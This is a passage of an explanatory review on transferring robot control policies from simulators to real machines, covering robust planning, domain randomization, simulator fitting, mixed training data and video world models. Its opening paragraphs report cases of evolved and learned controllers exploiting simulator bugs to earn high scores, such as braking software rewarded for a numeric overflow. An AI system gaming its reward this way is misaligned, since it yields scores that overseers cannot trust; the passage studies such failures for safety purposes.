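Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose feet sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed the feet back out, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor.

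The most worrying case for safety involved brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the pressure on a braking cable, scoring it higher when it put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, but they applied forces so large that the computer couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero. The simulator therefore gave its best scores to some of the most violent braking possible.

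Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such exploits are. The researchers also noticed these cases because the results looked absurd or too good to be true. An exploit that added a few percent to a plausible score would be easier to miss.

Kadian and colleagues found a less conspicuous exploit when they ran nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a 3D-scanned replica of it. The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18, largely because the simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it. Agents had learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stopped on contact. After the researchers adjusted a few simulator settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

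The same simulator still allowed sliding by default when Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) wrote *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*. They trained and tested several designs with sliding on and with it off. One design reached its goal in 83.6 percent of episodes with sliding and 31.7 percent without. Another, whose vision system had learned to compare images before this training, dropped only from 90.5 to 81.7 percent.

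The simulated fish exploited an omission in its fluid model, which calculated thrust from the speed of the tail alone. A stroke half as wide but repeated twice as often therefore produced the same thrust, and a policy that could command the motor directly settled on a small, rapid flutter. Only 44 percent of the power in its tail movements lay below 4 Hz, the highest frequency at which Maloney and colleagues had checked the fluid model. They therefore let the deployed policy control only the shape and timing of a rhythmic stroke, and capped its frequency. In simulation, this kept 97 percent of the power below 4 Hz. The flutter might have worked on the real fish, but they never tried it and had no measurements to justify trusting it.

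### Planning for the worst world in a set

Robust Markov decision processes address the problem by replacing the single simulator with a set of possible ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions that might be the real one, then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

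$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi, P),$$

where *J* is the expected discounted reward. Grand-Clément relates this to a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the transitions in the set that hurt the policy most. An error that makes a policy look good in one simulator is then of little use if another simulator in the set does not share it.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) gives a formal argument for this approach. It proves that in some problems with just two possible worlds, the best policy for one world has a worst-case shortfall as large, up to a constant factor, as that of an arbitrary policy.

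Robustness can lower a policy's performance in ordinary conditions. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor, worth 100 points when the floor is dry and 40 when it is wet, or a long one worth 80 either way. If the uncertainty set includes a wet floor, the robust policy takes the long corridor and gives up 20 points on every dry day. If the worst condition in the set is a damp floor, on which the short corridor is worth 85, the robust policy takes the short one. Neither policy's guarantee covers conditions the designer left out of the set, such as an oil spill.

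Researchers usually assume that the set has a property called rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose the transitions in each state independently and makes the best policy easier to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that this assumption can be very conservative when the same few factors affect many states. A weak battery, for instance, affects a robot in every state, but a rectangular set lets the opponent make the battery weak in one state and strong in the next. The policy then has to prepare for combinations of conditions that cannot occur. The 2018 paper avoids this by making all the transitions depend on a small number of shared factors.

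As and colleagues use a less demanding form of pessimism. Their method trains a policy in many variants of a simulator and adds a safety penalty wherever the variants' predictions of what happens next differ. They acknowledge that this can keep a policy away from high-reward regions that are safe, though on two real robots the method matched or outperformed training without the penalty. The differences are a good guide to the real error only if reality is close to the variants. If none of the variants models the battery, for example, their predictions can be similar but wrong.

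Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that guarantees for an assumed set do not show whether a particular policy is safe on a particular machine. They propose testing each new policy on recordings of a trusted policy running the real machine. The test gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would have been more likely to take, and uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's expected safety cost. Simulator errors affect how much real data the test needs, but not the validity of the limit. The recordings contain no evidence about actions that the trusted policy never takes, so the new policy cannot differ much from the trusted one. The method also needs a safe policy to start from.

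## How does domain randomization work, and what has it achieved on robots?

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will behave like one more version. Jakobi's minimal simulators relied on the same principle in the 1990s, and from 2016 roboticists applied it to deep neural networks. Policies trained this way have since worked on real drones, arms, hands and legged robots without real-world training. But engineers have often needed the real robot to find out what to vary in the simulator and by how much.

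### An average over many simulators

The designer first lists the simulator settings that might be wrong, such as the weight of an object or the colour of a wall, and gives each one a range. Let μ stand for one complete choice of settings, and ρ for the distribution from which the computer draws it. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, look for the policy π that maximizes

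$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big],$$

where *J*(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward over one episode in the simulator with settings μ. The formula averages that figure over all the simulators.

At the start of each training episode, the computer draws a new μ and sets up the simulator accordingly. The policy runs until the episode ends, and the learning algorithm then adjusts it using the recorded states, actions and rewards. Some settings, such as masses, stay fixed for a whole episode, while others, such as sensor noise, change at every step. The policy never receives μ, because no real robot could supply it. Peng and colleagues did give μ to a second network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This network helps training, and the robot doesn't need it afterwards.

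Robust Markov decision processes optimize a policy for the worst simulator in a set. Domain randomization maximizes average reward across the set, so the policy's caution depends on how often a hazard appears in training. Suppose a walking robot cannot detect whether the floor is icy. Walking fast earns 100 points on a dry floor and 0 on ice, where the robot falls, while walking slowly earns 70 on either. If 40 percent of the simulated floors are icy, walking fast averages 60 points, so the robot learns to walk slowly everywhere. If only 10 percent are icy, walking fast averages 90, so the robot learns to walk fast and falls on every icy floor despite having trained on ice.

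### Varying what the robot sees

Visual randomization varies textures, lighting and camera positions to teach the network to ignore them. The colour of a wall, for example, doesn't affect where a drone can fly.

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, tried this with a small drone that flew indoors using a single camera. They built simulated hallways with random wall textures, lights and furniture. Their network divided each camera image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells and estimated how well flying towards each cell would avoid collisions. The many collisions needed to learn this all happened in the simulator.

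They then flew a real drone through two buildings at Berkeley. It collided 6 times in 164 metres in the first building and 4 times in 55 metres in the second, which had narrower hallways. An earlier version of the network, which could only recognize free space within a metre, collided 13 and 7 times over nearly the same distances. In a simulated hallway with realistic textures, about 40 percent of the learned policy's flights covered 1.2 kilometres without a collision, whereas the real drone averaged 27 metres between collisions even in the easier building. The courses differed, so this comparison doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap exactly, but it suggests the gap is large.

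Varied simulations can train a network better than realistic ones. Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to recognize free space and tested them on 620 real images. The network trained on random textures did better than one trained on a realistic scan of a hallway much like those in the test.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) asked whether the method was precise enough for grasping. Their network learned to locate objects on a table from simulated images labelled with the correct positions, rather than by trial and error. The textures were random colours, gradients and checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. On real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy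 clutter.

When Tobin and colleagues left objects other than the target out of the simulated training scenes, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Accuracy also fell markedly when they trained with fewer than 1,000 textures.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) compared training with and without visual randomization for a vision network that estimated a cube's orientation. Without randomization, the network's error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, which is no better than guessing. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Other visual tasks have kept a larger gap between simulation and reality. *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022) cites a policy that learned to find an object in a maze and succeeded 72 percent of the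 time in simulation but 46 percent in reality.

### Varying how things move

A policy usually cannot ignore differences in physics, since a heavy object needs a harder push than a light one. Peng and colleagues studied a task of this kind, using a robot arm with seven joints to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 settings in their simulator instead of trying hard to match it to the real arm, which moved quite differently from the simulated one when given the same commands. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times its default.

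A policy trained without randomization failed all 10 of its trials on the real arm. Of the policies trained with randomization, one given only the current state succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials, and one also given the previous eight states and actions succeeded in 70 percent of 20 trials. A recurrent network, which carries a learned summary of the past from step to step, did best. It succeeded in 89 percent of 28 real trials, close to its 91 percent in simulation.

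In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a humanoid hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block. It earned 5 points for each orientation it reached and lost 20 for a drop. The researchers knew their simulator was wrong in several ways. For example, it applied force directly at the joints, whereas tendons move the joints of the real hand, and it treated all contacts as rigid.

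The researchers varied masses by up to 50 percent and friction by up to 30 percent. They also imitated effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed commands and tracking markers that briefly disappear. To account for anything else they had missed, they applied small random pushes to the block. They didn't let the policy use the hand's touch sensors because the real readings change with temperature and air pressure, which would have been hard to simulate.

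The policy reached a median of 13 orientations in a row on the real hand. In simulation it reached a median of 50, the most the researchers allowed in a trial. A policy trained without randomization reached a median of 0 on the real hand.

### How memory helps

Sometimes a policy needs memory because no fixed response works in every simulator. Suppose a robot's motor might be wired backwards, so the same command turns the wheel forwards in some simulators and backwards in others. A policy that receives only the robot's current position must give the same command in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. A policy with memory can give the motor a small command, detect which way the wheel turns, and choose its next command accordingly. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives similar mathematical examples, in which no controller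 that multiplies the current state by fixed numbers can keep every system in a set stable, but one that also uses a short history can.

Akkaya and colleagues looked for such learning in a policy that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint, it failed much more often at first and then less often as it adjusted. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial, but soon more than 80 percent were correct. Predictions about the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60 percent accuracy.

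This adaptation creates a safety risk because the policy still has to explore in the real world to identify the physics, and it does so when it knows least about the machine it is controlling. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before the policy's memory held enough information. Dropping a cube does little harm, but a policy that had to learn a helicopter's weight in flight might crash it before adapting.

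### Ranges that widen themselves

Andrychowicz and colleagues spent months manually adjusting their randomization ranges and checking the results on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated much of this work with automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand and widens the ranges as the policy improves.

In some training episodes, the program fixes one setting, such as the size of the cube, at one end of its current range, draws the other settings at random, and records how well the policy does. In the other episodes, it draws every setting from within its current range. Once the program has enough results for one end of a range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back in. By the end of training, simulated gravity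 varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although gravity in the laboratory was constant.

Akkaya and colleagues first compared policies on the block task, running 10 trials of each on the real robot. The figures are the average number of successes in a row, out of a possible 50.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
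| New policy, ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth policies differed only in their ranges. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation but achieved only a fifth as many successes on the real hand, so the simulated scores did not predict which policy would work better on the robot. The researchers attributed the fall in the 2018 policy's score to later changes in the hardware and the simulator, which suggests that the hand-set ranges had suited one particular version of the robot. The last policy had wider ranges but also more training and computing power, so its score does not show how much the extra randomization contributed.

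The team then trained a policy for the Rubik's Cube on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only carried out the turns. In each trial, the hand had to apply a fixed scramble to a solved cube. This required 43 successful moves and is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one move. The best policy completed the whole scramble in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. These trials used a cube with sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system relied on cameras alone, it completed half the scramble in 2 of 10 trials and never finished it.

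### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which domain randomization must succeed. They measure failure by how much less reward the policy earns in the real world than the best possible policy there would. Their proofs assume that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly, that the policy has memory, that training finds the policy with the highest average reward, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average.

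The proof for a finite number of simulators, *M*, begins by assuming that some policy has a shortfall of at most *C* in every simulator. Its shortfalls then add up to at most *MC*. The policy with the highest average reward has the smallest possible total, so its shortfalls also add up to at most *MC*. Since no shortfall can be negative, none can exceed the total, so this policy's shortfall in the simulator that matches reality is at most *MC*.

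It remains to find a policy with a small *C*. Chen and colleagues built one that learns which simulator it is in while it acts. For tasks lasting *H* steps, this gives

$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

The total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the task's length, *H*, so the average loss per step is smaller in longer tasks. If every pair of simulators behaves clearly differently after at least one action, the total grows more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of *H*. Without that condition, no policy can in general do better than square-root growth.

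In practice, randomization draws settings from continuous ranges, so the number of possible simulators is infinite. The guarantee then also requires that the policy's reward change gradually between similar simulators, and the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw is close to reality. With 95 independent settings, as in the pushing task, only about one draw in 22,000 is close on all of them, even if "close" covers 90 percent of each range. The real arm did far better than this weak guarantee, perhaps because many of the settings hardly mattered.

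The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is a version of ergodicity, which a crashed helicopter violates. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to *H*, the worst possible rate. Their theory therefore helps explain how randomized policies transfer skills to real robots, but it provides no guarantees when accidents are irreversible.

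### The record since 2022

Later work on robot hands needed much less computing. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a cheaper, four-fingered hand trained with automatic randomization for 60 hours, whereas OpenAI's longest runs had taken months. Guided by cameras, the real hand averaged 23 successes in a row in trials capped at 50, and its best uncapped trial reached 112. The average is below OpenAI's best of 32, but the hands were too different to compare the methods fairly.

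Legged robots and drones have produced the most impressive real-world results. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomization with helping four-legged robots walk on difficult terrain and drones beat human champions at racing. They also describe humanoid robots that learned to walk in simulation. In one approach, researchers first trained a teacher policy with information available only in the simulator. A second policy, limited to what the real robot can sense, then learned partly by imitating the teacher.

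Randomization alone does not explain these successes. Aljalbout and colleagues cite the same work on four-legged robots and racing drones as evidence for system identification, so those teams had also matched their simulators to the real machines. Winning a race shows that a policy can fly well, but it doesn't show how often the policy crashes. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, some of them critical.

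*EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the DeXtreme task and automatic randomization to test a way of guiding a robot hand's exploration with human hand postures. Its best policy averaged 12.3 successes in a row, but only in simulation, so the figure is not comparable to the 23 on the real hand.

### Too much variation, and too little

Randomizing over wide ranges can produce a policy that is mediocre across all of them. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a simulated pendulum without giving them its mass or length, and used a second simulator to stand in for reality. A policy trained across the whole plausible range, which included the true values, scored −749 (higher is better), barely better than the −771 of a policy trained only on a wrong initial guess. A policy trained on values estimated from measurements scored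 −337.

Varying the simulator's settings probably does less harm in general than the pendulum results suggest. The pendulum had only two unknown settings, both easy to measure, and Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that the policy trained on wide ranges may have needed longer training. They used a standard learning algorithm whose usual form has no memory, so the policy may have been unable to tell which pendulum it was controlling. They expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves out part of the physics, as robot simulators generally do.

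Randomization can also miss a setting entirely. Automatic randomization widens a range as far as the policy can cope, which may be more or less than reality requires, but people still choose which settings have ranges. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of leaving settings out. A policy trained with all their chosen settings varied succeeded 89 percent of the time on a real robot arm. Success fell to 29 percent when the delay between actions was kept constant in training, and to 25 percent when sensor noise was left out. It fell only to 64 percent when the arm's masses were not varied, though these might seem just as important. A team that overlooked the delay would not have seen the problem in its own simulator.

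Randomized policies tolerate some changes that nobody planned for. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the arm still succeeded 91 percent of the time. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on their robot hand and tied some of its fingers together, and it could still turn the cube's faces, though they didn't measure how often. The chips and the glove changed friction, which both teams had varied widely in training. Sadeghi and Levine's drone, however, flew straight into a glass door that reflected the hallway. None of its simulated hallways had contained a reflective door.

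## Can real data make a simulator accurate enough?

Engineers can often make a simulator accurate enough to teach a robot a particular skill, sometimes with only a few minutes of measurements from the real robot. Robots that practised in such simulators have run, jumped and got up after falls. But measurements improve a simulator mainly for conditions like the ones measured, and engineers have few measurements of accidents.

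### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification replaces guesses about a robot with values fitted to its recorded movements. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, applied it to a four-legged Go2 robot carrying a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its weight. They recorded the robot moving and cut the recordings into short clips. For each clip, they started the simulated robot in the same state, replayed the same commands, and compared its movements with the real ones. In essence, they looked for

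$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\| x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) \big\|^2,$$

where *x* is the robot's state and θ contains its mass, its balance and the strength of its motors. A search program tried many values of θ in parallel and concentrated on those that fitted best. The equations matter as well as the numbers. Real motors deliver less torque than commanded when they work hard, and adding this effect to the simulator cut the error in a forward jump by 45 percent.

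A robot that only walks in a straight line provides little information about how its load resists turning. So after a first round of recordings, the researchers calculated which commands would make the robot's motion depend most strongly on the unknown values, and gave those commands to an existing walking policy. They avoided training a new policy to explore because such policies can behave erratically. The chosen commands produced faster movement and more high-torque gaits, such as pronking, in which the robot springs off all four feet at once.

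They then trained new policies in the fitted simulator and ran them on the real robot. On an 85 cm jump, the average error was 3.6 cm, about half that of a policy trained with the original values. Adding wider randomization to training with the original values made the error 75 percent larger. Wider randomization helped when the robot had to tilt its body on command, but fitting the simulator helped more.

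Fitted values can go out of date. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear changes a robot's stiffness and vibrations, so engineers may have to measure them again.

### Learning the part that nobody can model

Fitting only works if the simulator's equations have roughly the right form. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, lacked such equations for the joints of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Standard physics describes its rigid limbs well, but each of its twelve joints has a motor that drives it through a spring, and several layers of software delay the commands. An earlier mathematical model of these joints had nearly a hundred parameters and was still too inaccurate.

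The researchers trained a small neural network to replace the model. It predicts a joint's torque from the joint's velocity and the difference between its actual and commanded positions, using values from the current moment and from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. To collect data, they made the robot step at many different speeds while someone disturbed it by hand. They recorded all twelve joints 400 times a second, so less than four minutes produced over a million samples. The simulator then used ordinary physics for the limbs and the network for the torques.

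Policies trained with idealized actuators could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. Neither could policies trained with a mathematical model that Hwangbo and colleagues had tuned for more than a week. A policy trained with the network ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 percent above the robot's previous record and close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation. Another got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the researchers tried, one of them almost upside down. The policies kept working for over three months, even after the researchers fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer. They had also randomized the robot's masses in training, so the network may not be the only reason for this robustness.

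The network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres on recordings held out of its training. On the movements of the trained policies, its error was 0.97, still far below the idealized model's 5.74. The network's error rose by 30 percent because the policies moved differently from the robot in the recordings. Singh's learned simulators of a walking robot failed for the same reason, with much worse results.

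### Adapting on the move

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot to walk on ground where collecting data first would be unsafe. An inexperienced robot would keep falling on rocks, so even three to five minutes of data collection might damage it badly. They therefore trained their robot, a 12 kg A1, entirely in simulation. The only real data it used came from its own last half-second of movement.

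This method is called rapid motor adaptation. In its first stage, the policy received eight numbers, compressed from 17 that described the true simulated conditions, such as friction, load and motor strength. A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last 50 states and actions. This is possible because conditions affect how the robot moves. For example, a leg responds differently to the same command when the robot carries a load. The second network was trained while the simulated robot acted on that network's own poor estimates, so it also learned from stumbles. On the real robot, it updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy chooses actions a hundred times a second.

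In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for a policy that relied on randomization alone and 76.2 percent for one that was given the true conditions. The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, although the simulator had no soft ground or vegetation. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of runs, and it walked down hiking-trail steps in 70 percent.

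The estimate can change only after the ground has affected the robot's movement, so on the oily sheet the robot slips before it adapts. That is acceptable on a laboratory floor but not at the edge of a roof. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that sudden drops on stairs sometimes caused failures, and expected that a truly reliable robot would also need cameras.

### Mixing simulated and real examples

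Engineers can also leave the simulator as it is and train the policy on real data alongside simulated data, which roboticists call co-training. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, studied a robot arm that uses cameras to push a T-shaped block into position. The policy learned by copying demonstrations. A person steered the real arm through 10, 50 or 150 of them, and a planning program generated 500 or 2,000 more in simulation. Training minimized

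$$L = \alpha L_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{sim}},$$

where each *L* measures how poorly the policy reproduces one set of demonstrations and α sets the weight of the real ones. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised success from 2 to 14 out of 20 trials. With 50, it raised success from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any help from simulation. The researchers ran further experiments with a second simulator in place of reality. The benefit of more simulated demonstrations eventually levelled off, and more demonstrations from the target environment were needed to go further.

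In those experiments, making the two sets of images look exactly alike made the policy worse. The physics still differed, so scenes that looked the same required different actions, and the policy had no way to identify which physics applied. Labelling each example with its source improved performance. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern inside the networks. Mixed training works best when a network's representations of simulated and real scenes are similar but still distinguishable, and strengthening both properties raised success by about 20 percent.

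The method also works for a wider range of tasks. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested it on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, and average success rose from 45 to 83 percent. On one task the best mixture was 99 percent simulated, but raising the simulated share towards 99.9 percent cut success from 95 to 60 percent, so a small share of real data can evidently matter a great deal. In both studies the policies learned by copying successful demonstrations. The simulator gave them more examples to copy but no trial and error, so they had little opportunity to learn about danger.

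### Measuring more or randomizing more

Rizvi and Tomar used their simulated pendulum to study how to spend limited time on a real robot. They estimated the pendulum's mass and length from up to 50 recorded runs, then trained policies with narrow or wide randomization around the estimates. The first five runs raised the score from −771 to about −420 and the next five to −344, but another forty added only 7 points. Once they had any measurements, wider randomization never helped, and the widest range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. With twice as much sensor noise, the score took closer to 50 runs to level off.

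The study recommends measuring whatever can be measured and randomizing what remains uncertain, but its test system, a pendulum with only two unknowns, favours measurement. It also acknowledges that the random commands used for measurement could be risky on real hardware. The study did not include actuator networks, adaptation or mixed training data, so its results don't show how a team should divide its effort among all these methods.

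### When a cruder simulator works better

More accurate physics is not always worth the extra computation. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings with a depth camera. Their detailed simulators calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. Their crude simulator did not model the legs. Once a second, it moved the robot to where its commanded speed would take it, unless the robot would hit something there.

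On a real Spot robot in an office lobby, policies trained in the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 trials, while policies trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40 and 67 percent of trials. The robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle about 3 times per trial with the crude simulator's policies and 41 times with policies from the detailed version of the same software. These differences are large, though 15 trials in one lobby is a small sample.

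Part of the explanation is speed. In one comparison, a policy completed 500 million steps of practice in three days in the crude simulator, but only 50 million in seven days in the detailed one. The detailed physics was also partly wrong, and policies adapted to its errors. For a different robot, a policy that succeeded in 50 percent of episodes in one detailed simulator succeeded in only 22 percent in another. Finally, Spot walks using its manufacturer's own software, which the researchers could not copy into a simulator. The crude simulator did not need a copy, because policies trained in it chose only a speed and direction, and the manufacturer's software handled the walking.

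Hwangbo and colleagues' policies controlled the joints directly, so errors in torque made the robot fall. The two studies are compatible because a simulator has to be accurate about whatever the policy controls. Truong and colleagues expect delicate handwork and low-level walking to need detailed physics. They also used real data in their crude simulator, measuring the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speed 6,000 times and adding similar errors during training. This made Spot's routes about 5 percent more efficient. But the simulator didn't model legs or falls, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid falling and relied on Spot's own software for that.

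### Simulators learned from video

To simulate a kitchen with ordinary physics, someone has to specify the shape, weight and friction of every object. A world model learns to predict what follows from an action, and some avoid this work by generating the camera images directly.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that the team built at Google DeepMind from Veo 2, a model trained on a large collection of videos to turn random noise into footage. The team trained the model further on recordings of robots at work. The simulator takes the current camera images and a planned sequence of robot positions, and generates the images that should follow. It generates the views from four cameras together to keep them consistent.

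To test a policy, the researchers start with an image of a real scene. The policy chooses its next movements, the model generates the resulting video, and the policy chooses again based on the generated images. This continues for eight seconds, then a person judges whether the robot completed the task. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) instead used a model that interprets images and text to judge the results.

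World models can also help train policies, by generating extra training data or by serving as the environment for reinforcement learning (Tu, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is the riskier use because it rewards a policy for exploiting the model's mistakes.

### Do generated trials match real ones?

Choromanski and colleagues compared their model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight policies and five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. They also changed the scenes, for example by adding soft toys or replacing the object to be moved. For their best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86.

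A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise in a straight line with the real rates, but they can still all be wrong. Suppose three policies succeed 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time in reality, and a model predicts 60, 80 and 100 percent. The correlation and ranking are perfect, yet the model predicts that the best policy never fails. This error hardly affects a team choosing which policy to develop further, but it could mislead a team deciding whether a policy is safe to use.

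Optimistic errors like this are common. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, though the comparison used only five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing world models often generate a successful grasp when the real outcome is a miss, especially for weak policies. The paper's model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real trials.

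*PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's autonomous play, reports a similarly high correlation of 0.88 with real trials. However, rankings can change with the video model's settings. These models refine each video in several passes, and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two passes, some models ranked two well-known policies in the wrong order.

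*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the generated video. A policy trained inside the model is likely to do both, so accurate rankings of existing policies are weak evidence that the model is safe to train in.

### Accidents missing from the data

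*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a world model should reproduce each policy's risks as well as its ranking and success rate. Choromanski and colleagues looked for such risks by editing hazards into images and letting a policy act in the generated scenes. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand after being told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with scissors still inside. The researchers then recreated the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

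The 2016 proposal was meant to enable this kind of discovery, in which simulation reveals a danger before anyone gets hurt. But the model could reveal these hazards by predicting only where the robot would move, without predicting what happens to a hand or a screen under pressure. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere in the simulation. Their examples confirm that some predicted hazards are real, but don't show how many real hazards the model missed.

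A learned simulator needs recordings of accidents to predict accidents well, yet engineers use simulators largely to avoid having accidents. Tu and colleagues point out that robot datasets consist mostly of successes. To compensate, they altered the actions from successful recordings, for instance by shifting the gripper or closing it at the wrong time. The model generated several videos of each altered attempt, and training favoured those that followed the commands and looked physically plausible. This required no real footage of the failures. The method may work well for a gripper that misses a cup, since engineers can easily check what a real miss looks like. For a serious accident, they would have to trust the plausibility score without a recording to check it against.

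Known physics can fill some of the gap. A robot's load weighs the same during a fall as during a walk, so engineers can measure it safely and use the value to simulate both. For a similar reason, Abbeel and colleagues could model helicopter flips using only data from upright flights. But ordinary operation reveals little about when a leg will snap or how a startled person will react. Even measurements that seem safe become harder to make as machines get less stable. Sobanbabu and colleagues learned the most from fast, forceful movements, which they did not try on a humanoid, partly because of the safety risks.

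Ng and colleagues' helicopter simulator recorded a crash and ended the flight when it had too little data to continue. A video model has no such built-in stop, and can generate convincing footage of a safe outcome in a situation its training data never covered.

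## Can robots learn safely in the real world without a simulator?

Robots can learn some tasks safely without a simulator. They have learned to grasp objects, walk and assemble computer parts by trial and error on real hardware, often within hours. Most mistakes in these tasks had minor consequences, and people or software limited the damage. Every such protection depends on knowing something about the danger beforehand, and a simulator is one way to get that knowledge.

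### From months of grasping to minutes of walking

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. The arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, in about 800 robot-hours. Random movements would rarely have picked anything up, so a simple hand-written program made the first attempts and succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time. The learned policy took over once it reached 50 percent success. After another 28,000 attempts, it succeeded 96 percent of the time on objects it had never practised with.

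People changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. Software scored each attempt by comparing camera images. The arms could be left alone because a missed grasp usually leaves the object in the bin for another try. The bin was therefore close to ergodic, meaning that almost any mistake could be undone.

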